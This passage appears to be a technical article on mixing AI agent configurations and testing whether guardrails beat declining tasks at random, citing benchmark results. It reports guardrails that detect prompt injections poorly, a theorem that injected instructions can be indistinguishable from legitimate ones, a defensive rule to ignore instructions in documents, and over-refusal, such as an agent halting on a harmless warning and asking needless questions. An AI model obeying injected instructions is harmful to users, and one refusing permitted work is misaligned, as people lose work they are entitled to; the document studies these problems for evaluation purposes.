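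Each additional capped measure can add one more configuration to the mix. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that with K measures, a mix of at most K fixed policies is enough in the problems they study. An operator who wants to maximize success under caps on both violations and cost might therefore need to draw from three configurations.

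Whether the hull or the staircase is the right line depends partly on what the reader wants to know. Someone who has settled on an exchange rate between violations and success can pick a corner and ignore everything between corners. Someone with a fixed cap needs to know whether random mixing is acceptable, and sometimes it isn't. The 2014 survey gives medical treatment as a case where tossing a coin may be unethical. Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed rules because they are easier to debug and because attackers can exploit a random defence by trying again.

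### What the theorem requires

Four conditions have to hold for a mix to land on the line:

- Both measures are averages over tasks.
- Both configurations' rates describe the same distribution of tasks, and the mix will face that distribution too.
- The coin is independent of the task.
- One draw governs the whole task.

The first condition covers more than the chart's two axes. Any number measured on each run and then averaged mixes in the same way, including cost per task and the share of runs that are both complete and free of violations. If 38% of A's runs and 64% of C's were complete and safe, the figure for the fair mix would be 51%. A median, a worst case or a rate per tool call need not mix this way.

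The theorem also holds when evaluators measure safety and success on separate tasks, since each rate is still an average. The operator doesn't have to know which kind of task has arrived, as long as the random choice uses the same probabilities for both kinds.

The second condition fails in small ways even within one benchmark. One analysis in the Princeton appendix leaves a task out of the time and cost figures for an agent called LATS, because LATS was still working on it after five hours. A mix that included LATS would sometimes run it on that task, so a line drawn to the plotted point would understate the mix's cost. The omission probably made little difference to the frontier, since the complex agents were no more accurate than simple baselines and some cost far more.

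The third condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose half of the tasks require reading content from outside the company, and A and C perform as follows (unsafe-action rate / success rate, in per cent):

| Configuration | Outside content | Other tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 30 | 0 / 50 | 2 / 40 |
| C | 18 / 64 | 2 / 80 | 10 / 72 |

If employees choose the configuration themselves, they might use C for outside content, where A fails most often, and A for everything else. Each configuration still handles half of the tasks, but the result is 9% unsafe and 57% successful, below the 68% success on the line between A and C at that unsafe rate. The opposite assignment would give 3% and 55%, which is above the line. Knowing that C handles half the tasks is enough to predict the result only if the choice was random.

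### One draw per task or one per step

An agent takes many steps in a task, so an operator could also toss the coin before each step. This is a different policy, which the theorem does not cover.

Suppose a task has two steps, each of which can follow either of two plans, and the task succeeds only if both steps follow the same plan. Configuration X always follows the first plan and Y always follows the second, so each succeeds every time. A mix that chooses between X and Y with one fair draw per task also succeeds every time. If it makes a new draw before each step, the two steps match only half the time, so the success rate falls to 50%. With ten steps that all had to match, the rate would be 1 in 512.

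Choosing at each step instead of once per task can raise or lower the share of unsafe runs. If Y breaks a rule at every step and X never does, choosing between them once with equal probability for a two-step task makes half of the runs unsafe. Choosing separately at each step makes three-quarters of them unsafe, because a single step under Y is enough. But if harm requires both steps to run under Y, such as reading a password and then sending it to someone, separate choices reduce the unsafe share from half to a quarter.

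Kilian Lieret, writing for SWE-bench (2025), a benchmark of real software problems, had a simple coding agent choose at random between two language models at every step. One pair of models solved more problems this way, while three other pairs showed no clear effect. Choosing at random once per task should solve about as many problems as the two models solve on average, as shown in the last column.

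| Models, drawn at every step | Solved, out of 50 | Average of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 20 | 24 |

Only the first result is far from the average. With 50 problems, chance can easily move a score by three or four, so the last three rows are consistent with no effect. The first result might also be partly due to chance, since it is the best of several combinations, but a larger test gives it some support. When the agent alternated between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 on the full set of 500 problems, it solved 333, again more than either model alone.

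These agents didn't fail like the two-plan example, probably because each model could read everything the other had done and continue from there. The post suggests that a mix by steps can also differ from an average because either model could end the run by submitting its work. The runs therefore tended to follow the pattern of the model that submits earlier. The experiment measured success and cost but not violations, so it can't show where such a mix would fall on a safety–success chart.

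Drawing less often than once per task causes a different problem. A company that tosses one coin at launch and runs the selected configuration on every task has the same expected rates as the mix, but its actual rates will be A's or C's. If the toss selects C, the company will exceed its 6% cap for as long as the system runs.

### What the theory of sequential decisions adds

Mathematicians study such choices with Markov decision processes. In this model, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on either the whole history or only the current state.

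In work on problems with several objectives, the agent usually draws a policy at random once and keeps it. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) explicitly assumes that the agent picks a policy at the start and follows it from then on. The expected result is then the average of the policies' expected results, weighted by their probabilities, as in the three-line proof. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) likewise restricts mixing to whole episodes and warns that switching during an episode will probably produce erratic behaviour.

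The timing of the draw doesn't matter if the steps have no effect on each other. The 2014 survey describes a problem with one state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two measures. Always taking the third action is undominated among fixed choices, much like B. Choosing between the first two with a fair coin gives (1.5, 1.5) per step on average, whether the agent tosses it once or at every step, because earlier actions don't change later rewards.

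When steps do affect each other, an agent can still reproduce a single draw one step at a time if it remembers what it has done. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the construction. At each step the agent works out how likely each policy was to have taken the actions so far, and weights the policies accordingly:

probability of action a ∝ (1 − p) · P_X(history) · X(a) + p · P_Y(history) · Y(a)

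Here P_X(history) is the probability that X would have chosen the actions already taken, and X(a) is the probability that X would choose action a next. In the two-plan example, if the first step comes from X's plan, P_Y is zero, so the agent follows X for the second step and always succeeds. This construction works for any two policies, so the results that history-dependent policies can achieve form a convex set, which means that every point on the line between any two of them is reachable.

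Policies that look only at the current state offer no such guarantee. Grand-Clément's example has two possible environments and two actions. The first action pays off only in the first environment, the second only in the second, and each wasted step halves the value of whatever comes later. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. With fair coins, three rules do as follows:

| Rule | First environment | Second environment |
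|---|---|---|
| Draw one action at the start and repeat it | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Draw afresh at every step | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Draw once, then switch if the action fails | 0.75 | 3.00 |

This time, drawing afresh does better than the line between the two fixed rules, because it gives the agent a chance to try the other action. Remembering the failure and switching does better still. Taking turns may have helped GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 in a similar way, if one could make progress where the other was stuck.

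Grand-Clément also proves that when actions have the same effects for every objective, policies based only on the current state, with random choices where needed, can achieve everything that history-dependent policies can. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) makes the related point that considering only the current state loses no Pareto-optimal result in its setting. The same-effects condition is reasonable for an agent whose runs count towards both safety and success, provided that the state includes whatever matters later, such as which plan the agent has started. It fits less well when evaluators measure safety and success on separate tasks that look alike to the agent, since the same action can then have different effects.

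In some problems, the agent needs to randomise in only one state. Luo and Pappas study systems that run indefinitely and are judged by their long-run averages. They prove that neighbouring corners of the achievable region correspond to fixed policies that differ in exactly one state, so randomising in that state alone can reach any point on the edge between them.

The coin's weight then differs from the fraction of the way along the edge that the mixture reaches. Suppose the first policy visits the state where they differ on 10% of steps and the second on 30%. The system takes 10 steps on average to return to that state after a toss selects the first policy, and about 3.3 after a toss selects the second. With a fair coin, it therefore follows the first policy three-quarters of the time. To reach the midpoint, the coin must favour the second policy by three to one.

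A guardrail that can run at either of two neighbouring thresholds is a similar case. The two settings differ only in how they treat actions that score between the thresholds. If a task contains at most one such action, the operator can wait until it appears to pick a setting at random, and the result is the same as picking at the start. If a task may contain several, the operator has to keep the first pick for the rest of the task, or the mix may not fall on the line between the two settings.

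## Does a safeguard do better than declining tasks at random?

Any agent can be randomly mixed with the do-nothing agent. For each task, the operator runs the agent with a fixed probability and otherwise declines the task. Every configuration on a safety–success chart therefore has a random-refusal line, the straight line from its operating point to the do-nothing agent's.

A safeguard on or below this line makes the agent no safer than declining tasks at random would. The line is a useful standard even though nobody would want an assistant that turns away a quarter of all requests at random. The diagonal on a ROC graph has the same purpose. A medical test is worthless if it does no better than random guessing, which the diagonal represents.

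The comparison also needs little data, because drawing the random-refusal line requires only the undefended agent's results, which most guardrail papers include. The dominance test can identify a bad safeguard only if someone has tested a better configuration.

### Deriving the line

Suppose an undefended agent has violation rate v and success rate s, and the do-nothing agent scores zero on both. If the operator declines a share r of tasks at random, the mixing formula reduces to:

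violations = (1 − r) · v

success = (1 − r) · s

Both measurement designs give this result. Papers that use separate harmful and benign tasks often plot safety (100% minus the violation rate). On their charts, the line runs from the undefended agent to the corner at 100% safety and 0% usefulness.

When evaluators score both measures on the same runs, random refusal reduces the share of runs that are both complete and free of violations by the same factor, so it never increases the amount of work done properly.

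In both designs, the ratio of successes to violations stays constant along the line. A safeguard that lowers the violation rate beats random refusal if it raises this ratio, that is, if it removes a larger share of the violations than of the successes.

This test is easy to pass. In the running example, declining 40% of C's tasks at random gives 6% violations and 43% success. B passes the test against C because it has 50% success at the same violation rate, but the fair mix of A and C reaches 56%. Passing is therefore only weak evidence for a safeguard, although failing is strong evidence against it.

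### A guardrail on the line

In the online test by Lin and colleagues, SafePred, a guardrail that uses a language model to predict the consequences of actions, did almost exactly as well as declining tasks at random would. It raised the safety rate from 18.75% to 41.67% and lowered the utility rate from 94.23% to 67.31%.

To match SafePred's safety by random refusal, an operator would have to decline this share of tasks:

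r = (41.67 − 18.75) / (100 − 18.75) ≈ 0.28

Utility would then be about 0.72 × 94.23, or 67.7%. SafePred did no better than chance on this test, since it completed 35 benign cases and an agent declining tasks at random would complete 35.2 on average.

The undefended agent failed on 39 unsafe cases and completed 49 benign ones. SafePred reduced the unsafe failures by 11 (28%) and the benign completions by 14 (29%), which are nearly equal shares, as random refusal would produce. TS-Guard reduced them by 23 (59%) and 2 (4%). Random refusal at TS-Guard's level of safety would leave utility at about 39%, about 52 points below TS-Guard's actual 90.38%. The other five guardrails lie between 11 and 59 points above the random-refusal line.

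This result is calculated from published figures on 100 cases and is not a finding of Lin and colleagues. SafePred's safety rate varied by about two cases over their three repeated runs, and two more safe cases would put it 4.5 points above the line. The choice of cases adds further uncertainty, so SafePred might be somewhat better or worse than declining tasks at random. TS-Guard's margin is far too large for variation between runs or the choice of cases to explain.

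Another experiment in the same paper supports the verdict on SafePred. The guardrails judged recorded runs instead of supervising a live agent, so their results can be plotted on an ordinary ROC graph, where random guessing falls on the diagonal because it flags safe and unsafe runs equally often. On ASSE-Security, the benchmark that supplied the 100 online cases, SafePred did worse than guessing, flagging 14.7% of unsafe runs and 30.8% of safe ones. Fawcett points out that a classifier below the diagonal still carries information, because reversing its answers puts it above the diagonal. A reversed SafePred would flag 85.3% of the unsafe runs and 69.2% of the safe ones.

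SafePred does better on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, where it flagged 37.5% of unsafe runs and only 1.2% of safe ones. Other guardrails also fail on some benchmarks. On SafetyDrift, where danger builds up over several harmless-looking steps, four of the six guardrails compared with DreamGuard flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. The SafetyDrift percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so the samples are small.

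Comparison with random refusal also weakens the case for the two strictest policies in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, which no tested configuration dominated. The second-strictest policy prevented 59.7% of violations and succeeded in 13.3% of runs. Declining 59.7% of runs at random under the loosest policies should prevent about as many violations and leave a success rate of 14.3%. The strictest policy succeeded in 6.7% of runs, compared with an expected 11.4% under random refusal. With 45 runs per policy, these shortfalls amount to about two runs at most, which is too few to conclude that the policies are worse than random refusal, but the results provide no evidence that they are better.

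### Success and violations on the same runs

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) scored both measures on the same runs in *CLAWSBENCH*. They built mock versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, and wrote 44 tasks for agents to do in them. In 24 of these tasks the agent could do harm, for instance by forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails. They scored each run of these 24 tasks from −1 to 1, where a negative score means an unsafe action and a score of at least 0.8 means a safe completion. An agent that does nothing scores 0, so it has no unsafe actions and no safe completions, as the ratio test requires.

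Li and colleagues varied two additions to the agent's instructions. One was a set of "skills" documenting how to use each service. The other was a "meta prompt" with ten rules, five of them about safety, such as ignoring instructions that appear inside documents. Without either addition, agents in the OpenClaw harness acted unsafely in 0–4% of runs and completed the task safely in 0–2%. Li and colleagues describe such agents as "safe because unable", and they report the two rates together to distinguish them from careful agents.

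The next table shows the OpenClaw results when an agent that already had the skills also got the meta prompt. Each pair gives the safe-completion rate and the unsafe-action rate in per cent, and the ratio is the first divided by the second.

| Model | Skills only | Skills and meta prompt | Ratio without prompt | Ratio with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 / 18 | 26 / 23 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
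| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 / 9 | 48 / 13 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 / 18 | 48 / 10 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| GLM-5 | 41 / 29 | 48 / 23 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

For Gemini Pro and GLM-5, the prompt improved both rates, so the version without it is dominated and the ratio adds little.

Adding the prompt to skills raised Sonnet's safe completions by 15 points and its unsafe actions by 4 points. An operator who ran the version with the prompt on a random 69% of tasks and declined the rest would get 9% unsafe actions and 33% safe completions, the same figures as for skills alone. The prompt made Sonnet do more without making it more selective, so leaving it out to reduce violations works no better than keeping it and declining tasks at random.

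With Flash-Lite, leaving out the prompt is much worse than declining tasks at random. Without the prompt, the agent had fewer unsafe actions (18% against 23%) but completed only 8% of tasks safely. Keeping the prompt and declining enough tasks at random to reach the same 18% would still let the agent complete about 20% safely.

The exact match for Sonnet is partly luck. There are only 24 tasks, each repeated five times, so the 95% intervals for its unsafe-action rate are wide, at 3% to 18% without the prompt and 3% to 27% with it. Li and colleagues wrote the prompt after studying failures on 40 of the 44 tasks, so its benefits could be smaller on new tasks.

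The ratio can also help check whether a model is safe only because it refuses too much. With both additions, GPT-5.4 had 41% safe completions and 7% unsafe actions in OpenClaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% and 23%. Li and colleagues attribute part of GPT-5.4's low rate to over-refusal. In 39 runs, it stopped because it treated a harmless warning that authentication was disabled as an order to halt.

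Refusals of this kind have little to do with how dangerous a task is, so they should have much the same effect as declining tasks at random, which doesn't change the ratio of safe completions to unsafe actions. But GPT-5.4's ratio is 5.9 and Opus's is 2.2. Declining Opus's tasks at random until its unsafe-action rate fell to GPT-5.4's 7% would leave only 15% safe completions. Arbitrary refusals therefore can't explain the whole difference, although the intervals for the unsafe-action rates overlap (0–15% for GPT-5.4 and 8–40% for Opus).

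### A verifier that passes, barely

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a safeguard that checks each action before the agent takes it. The study ran two small open models on τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service with written policies. The baseline agent called tools directly. In the alternative, Triad, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and then checked it in a separate verifier role. A rejected action went back for revision, but after three rejections the agent carried out the last proposal anyway.

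Sah and colleagues divided successful runs into those with and without a policy violation. On airline tasks, with 150 runs per setting, the smaller model, GLM-4-9B, did as follows:

| Setting | Safe successes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool calls | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| Triad | 5.3% | 20.7% |
| Triad, with the policy rules in the verifier's prompt | 4.7% | 20.7% |

Triad cut unsafe successes by 26%. Declining 26% of tasks at random would have done the same but left safe successes at 0.5%, so Triad clearly did better than random declining, although safe successes rose only from one to eight. With the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, Triad raised unsafe successes from 22.7% to 24.7% and safe successes from zero to 0.7%, so there was no safety gain to compare with random declining.

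This ratio test is only partial because it leaves out violations in failed runs, which Sah and colleagues don't report separately for each setting. Those violations can harm a customer just as much. Counting only unsafe successes also makes a safeguard look better if it causes the agent to fail more often. Triad's overall success rate fell from 28.7% to 26.0%, too little to explain the drop in unsafe successes.

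Random refusal saves computing, since declined tasks use almost none. GLM-4-9B used about 58,000 tokens per airline task with direct calls and 130,000 with Triad. Declining 26% of tasks would have lowered the direct-call average to about 43,000. If a chart includes token use as a third measure, the points on the random-refusal line use fewer tokens as they get safer, and a verifier's benefits have to justify the extra tokens it uses.

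### When a safeguard cannot tell the cases apart

Some safeguards stay on the line for declining at random, however they are tuned. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay an invoice and says that the manager has approved it. The manager may really have approved it, or a fraudster may have written the same email. If the agent can't check, it has the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability p.

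Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, state this as a theorem. They compare a state in which an action is appropriate with an attacked state in which it isn't, and assume that the agent observes exactly the same things in each. Then:

P(act in the attacked state) + P(block in the legitimate state) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. If the agent follows a rule with no randomness, it makes one of the errors every time.

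On a chart with attacked cases on the horizontal axis and legitimate ones on the vertical, the agent's operating point is (p, p), which lies on the line that an always-acting agent would trace by refusing at random. A benchmark made entirely of such pairs also puts the agent on this line, even if p varies from pair to pair, because the two averages are still equal. A stricter threshold only moves the point along the line towards the corner where the agent never acts.

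If certain wordings appear more often in a benchmark's attacks than in its legitimate requests, the benchmark doesn't consist of such pairs, and a guardrail can beat the line by learning to flag those wordings.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that the theorem doesn't prove that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. Whether they exist depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm decides whether an action is appropriate. In the invoice example, access to a trustworthy record of approvals would distinguish the two cases, and the theorem would no longer apply. If a guardrail stays on the line for this reason, its operator needs to give it more information, because adjusting its settings won't help.

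The theorem doesn't explain SafePred's result. TS-Guard did far better on the same 100 cases, so most of them must have contained some sign of whether the task was dangerous.

### Doing nothing may not score zero

All the calculations so far assume that an agent which declines everything has no successes and no violations, but some benchmarks give such an agent credit. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks in which a violation is any change that the user didn't authorise. In 45 of them, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two emails with that subject, and the agent should ask which one the user means.

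These 45 tasks have no goal conditions, so the scoring program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. If none of the other goals is already met at the start, a do-nothing agent meets 45 of 201 goals, or 22.4%, without a single violation. The random-refusal line then ends at 22.4% success instead of zero. To apply the ratio test, an evaluator first has to subtract the do-nothing agent's scores:

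(success − success of doing nothing) / (violations − violations of doing nothing)

The correction makes a large difference to one of the paper's own experiments, which tested a prompt that tells the agent to stop and ask before it makes a change visible outside the workspace or acts on something the user didn't name. It used 115 tasks, including all 45 ambiguous ones, so an agent that does nothing meets 39.1% of the goals. The table compares the prompt with random refusal at the same violation rate, first with the correct end point and then with an end point of zero. All figures are percentages.

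| Model | Original prompt (violations / goals met) | Confirmation prompt | Random refusal, correct end point | Random refusal, end point of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3 / 95.7 | 5.2 / 79.1 | 55 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2 / 93.9 | 12.2 / 80.0 | 66 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3 / 97.4 | 7.0 / 84.3 | 56 | 28 |

The confirmation prompt beats random refusal by 14 to 29 points across all three models. An evaluator who assumed that an agent that does nothing scores zero would calculate a margin of 35 to 57 points.

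Giving credit for tasks where the agent had nothing to do also understates how much the prompt lowered success. GPT-5.4 met 110 goals before the change and 91 after it. All 19 losses came from the 70 unambiguous tasks, where the agent had something to do and the number of goals met fell from 65 to 46. The success rate dropped by 17 points overall but by 27 points on those tasks.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also measures needless questions directly, by counting unambiguous tasks in which the agent changes nothing, misses the goal and ends with a question. Among 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did this most often (17.3%), and it also had the lowest violation rate on the full benchmark (5.5%). Its caution was much more selective than declining tasks at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 85.6% of goals, whereas declining Gemini 3 Flash's tasks at random until its violation rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5% would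 leave about 55% of goals met.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. Li and colleagues' scoring doesn't penalise omissions, so an agent that ignored a request to lock down sensitive files would score zero, even though the files would stay exposed. In the navigation test *RT-Safe*, an agent that never moved might still suffer collisions.

If a benchmark counts such harm, the line ends to the right of zero, and ignoring this can make a good safeguard look bad. Suppose doing nothing leads to a violation on 6% of tasks, and an undefended agent has 10% violations and 72% success. A safeguard lowers violations to 7% and success to 40%. To reach 7% violations by declining tasks at random, an operator would have to decline three-quarters of them, leaving 18% success, so the safeguard is 22 points better than random refusal. If the line were wrongly drawn to zero violations, random refusal would appear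 to give 50% success at a 7% violation rate, and the safeguard would seem to do worse. Running a do-nothing agent through the benchmark once would show where the line ends and would take very little compute.

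## When does a random mix fail to deliver the plotted point?

The fair mix of A and C reaches 6% unsafe and 56% success because both figures are per-task averages and the coin flip is independent of the task. Operators and users often care about other quantities, such as the chance of a bad week or of three good results in a row. On these measures the mix can be far from the midpoint between A and C, even though its per-task rates match the prediction.

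The table shows five measures for A, C and the fair mix, which makes a new draw for every run. The calculations treat runs as independent and all tasks as equally hard.

| Measure | A | C | Midpoint | Fair mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation on one task | 2% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| At least one violation in ten tasks | 18.3% | 65.1% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| Three successes in a row | 6.4% | 37.3% | 21.9% | 17.6% |
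| At least one success in three attempts | 78.4% | 97.8% | 88.1% | 91.5% |
| Violations per 100 successes | 5.0 | 13.9 | 9.4 | 10.7 |

### A week of tasks

Suppose an employee gives the agent ten tasks in a week. A configuration with unsafe-action rate u gets through all ten without a violation with probability (1 − u)^10, so the chance of at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − u)^10

The mix has u = 6% on every task, which gives 46.1%, more than four points above the midpoint. The gap arises because each further point of u adds less to the weekly figure, as more of the extra violations fall in weeks that already had one. Going from 2% to 6% adds 27.8 points, but going from 6% to 10% adds only 19.0. When a curve flattens like this, its value at the average is higher than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). The gap can widen with more tasks. Over 40 tasks, the midpoint is 77.0%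 and the mix reaches 91.6%.

On a chart of weekly risk against success, the straight line from A to C shows 59% success at a weekly risk of 46.1%, but the mix achieves only 56%. That is still better than B, which has the same 6% rate per task, and therefore the same weekly risk, but only 50% success. The error comes from converting A and C to weekly figures before drawing the line. Mixing the per-task rates first and then converting the result gives the right answer.

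The operator could also toss the coin once per user and keep the result. The share of users with at least one violation in ten tasks then falls to 41.7%, but this is the average of a 65.1% chance for the half given the riskier agent and an 18.3% chance for the other half.

Users average 0.6 violations each over ten tasks, whether or not the draw is fixed. The fixed draw concentrates these violations on fewer users, so those who have any average 1.44 instead of 1.30. This is an improvement only if a user's second violation matters less than the first.

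### Succeeding every time

Someone who relies on an agent for a monthly job needs it to succeed every time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe the usual measures. For a given task, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

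When each attempt gets a new draw, the fair mix scores below the midpoint on pass^3 and above it on pass@3, because the two formulas curve in opposite directions. Mixing therefore suits a user who needs only one of several attempts to succeed better than a user who needs every attempt to succeed.

The table's figures assume that A has a 40% chance of success on every task and C a 72% chance. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so cubing an agent's average success rate can understate its pass^3. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Cubing that average gives a pass^3 of 4.3%, but the true figure is 13.4%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks.

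Differences between tasks can also make mixing do far worse than the table suggests. Suppose A always solves the same 40% of tasks and C always solves the same 72%. Their pass^3 scores are then 40% and 72%, with a midpoint of 56%. If C solves everything that A solves, the mix always succeeds on 40% of tasks. On the 32% that only C can solve, it succeeds three times in a row only if the coin lands on C each time, which has a 1/8 chance. The mix's pass^3 is therefore 40 + 32/8 = 44%. If the tasks A and C solve overlap as little as possible, on 12% of all tasks, it drops to 23%. The mix's average success rate is 56% in both cases, so the average doesn't reflect this drop.

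Some agents are this consistent on some tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, gave agents three attempts at each task. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either every time or never. On another group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached only 11.1%. Mixing two agents that both score zero cannot lower pass^3.

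A consistency score can fall even further. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on it. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If A always solves a task that C always fails, each scores 1 on it and the fair mix scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues take their concern with consistency from safety engineering, where flight software and reactor protection systems have to respond the same way every time.

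Predicting a mix's pass^k requires each configuration's success rate on each task, which takes several runs per task to estimate. But many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). With repeated runs, evaluators can sort tasks by whether an agent always, sometimes or never solves them, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. A mix loses most on tasks that one configuration always solves and the other doesn't.

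### Ratios and precision

Violations per success is a natural measure of the harm that comes with each completed task. The fair mix has 6 violations for every 56 successes, or 10.7 per 100, whereas the midpoint of the two configurations' ratios is 9.4. The mix is higher because C supplies 72 of every 112 successes, which gives its ratio 64% of the weight, not half. The correct method is to mix the violations and the successes separately and then divide.

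A less obvious ratio is the average severity of violations. Rabanser and colleagues score a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, then average over the runs that contain a violation. Suppose A's rare violations are all high-severity and C's are all low-severity. The midpoint of their average severities is 0.625, but the mix's average is 0.375 because C commits five of every six violations. Rabanser and colleagues also multiply average severity by the violation rate. This product is an average over all runs, so the mix's value lies on the straight line between A's and C's. It is 0.020 for A, 0.025 for C and 0.0225 for the mix.

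The same problem arose earlier with classifiers. Precision is the share of cases labelled positive that really are positive, and recall is the true-positive rate. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, showed that a straight line between two classifiers on a precision–recall chart usually overstates the precision of a random mix of the two, because the number of cases labelled positive, the denominator of precision, differs between them.

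The example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One classifier finds 5 positives with 5 false alarms, and the other finds 10 with 30 false alarms. Choosing between them with a weighted coin adds, on average, five false alarms for each extra positive found. The last column gives the precision calculated by linear interpolation between the two classifiers' precisions.

| Recall | True positives | False positives | Actual precision | Straight line |
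|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 15 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 20 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 0.45 | 9 | 25 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 30 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The error can be large when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich take a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and a classifier with perfect precision at a recall of 0.02. Joining that point to the ends of the chart with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031.

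They also proved that one curve dominates another on the precision–recall chart exactly when it dominates it on the ROC graph. The best achievable precision–recall curve therefore comes from drawing the hull on the ROC graph and converting the result. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) still recommends this curve for judging how well forecasts discriminate. Similarly, an agent developer who wants to know what share of a guardrail's alerts are real should mix the alert counts before calculating the share.

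### Medians, worst cases and gaps between groups

The median and other quantiles of a mix can jump when the mixing probability changes slightly. Suppose A takes one minute on every task and C takes nine. A 50/50 mix averages five minutes, as the theorem predicts. But the median is one minute if C handles 49% of tasks and nine if it handles 51%. The 95th percentile jumps once C's share passes 5%, so a company that promises to finish 95% of tasks within two minutes can't use C for 6% of them, even though the average would be only about a minute and a half.

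Mixing in even a tiny share of C makes the worst possible outcome as bad as C's. If C can delete a production database and A can't, a mix that uses C for one task in a hundred can delete it too, though it is less likely to than C alone.

Mixing can also do better than the line. Suppose one configuration is unsafe on 8% of email tasks and no file tasks, and another is unsafe on 8% of file tasks and no email tasks. Each has a worst rate of 8%, but a fair mix is unsafe on only 4% of each kind. Mixing A and C doesn't bring this benefit, because both are less safe on tasks with content from outside the company, where their rates of 4% and 18% average to 11%.

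*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for decisions such as who gets a loan. It compares the lender's expected gain with a measure of fairness between groups of applicants. When the coin picks the lending rule before an applicant arrives, the lender's expected gain and each group's average outcome are weighted averages of their values under the two rules. The fairness measure doesn't have to be, because it is a nonlinear function of the groups' average outcomes, such as the gap between them or the outcome of the worst-off group.

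For example, suppose one rule gives two equally large groups average benefits of 10 and 2, and another rule gives them 2 and 10. Each rule has a gap of 8, and so does the midpoint between their plotted points. Choosing between the rules with equal probability gives both groups an average of 6, so the gap is zero. With either of the two fairness measures Gupta and colleagues use, a mix is always at least as fair as the corresponding point on the line between the rules. They describe the attainable front as the hull of the fixed rules' results, but this understates their finding, because the mix in this example lies well beyond the hull.

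Their experiments used lending rules that become more random near the approval threshold rather than coin tosses between two fixed rules, so they don't test the proof directly. They measured the share of the chart's area that each front dominates. When the aim was a small gap and one rule applied to everyone, randomness raised this share on held-out data from 0.26 to 0.48 for synthetic credit and from 0.01 to 0.30 for a real home-credit dataset. It made no difference on hospital data (0.16 with or without it). When the aim was to help the worst-off group, the gains were close to zero throughout.

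A random mix can therefore miss the straight line between two configurations because the measure is curved, and whether it lands on the better or worse side depends on the measure. Weekly risk and pass^k are worse than at the midpoint, while gaps between groups are smaller.

### Different tasks, and people who try again

A mix can also miss the plotted point when both measures are ordinary averages. In the earlier example, half of the tasks involved outside content. If that share rises to 80% after launch, A moves to 3.2% unsafe and 34% success, and C to 14.8% and 67.2%. The fair mix is still halfway between them, at 9.0% unsafe and 50.6% success, but it now exceeds a 6% cap on the unsafe rate. To get back to 6%, the operator would have to cut C's share of tasks from 50% to 24%. Running the original benchmark more often would not reveal the problem because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out,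 extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks.

A milder version of this problem arises when evaluators pick the corners of the hull on the same data they report results on, because some corners will be there partly by luck. Davis and Goadrich recommend choosing thresholds on a separate tuning set and then plotting them on the test data, even if the result is no longer a perfect hull. Kramár and colleagues swept thresholds on their test data for the Gemini frontier and judged this harmless because they were varying only one parameter.

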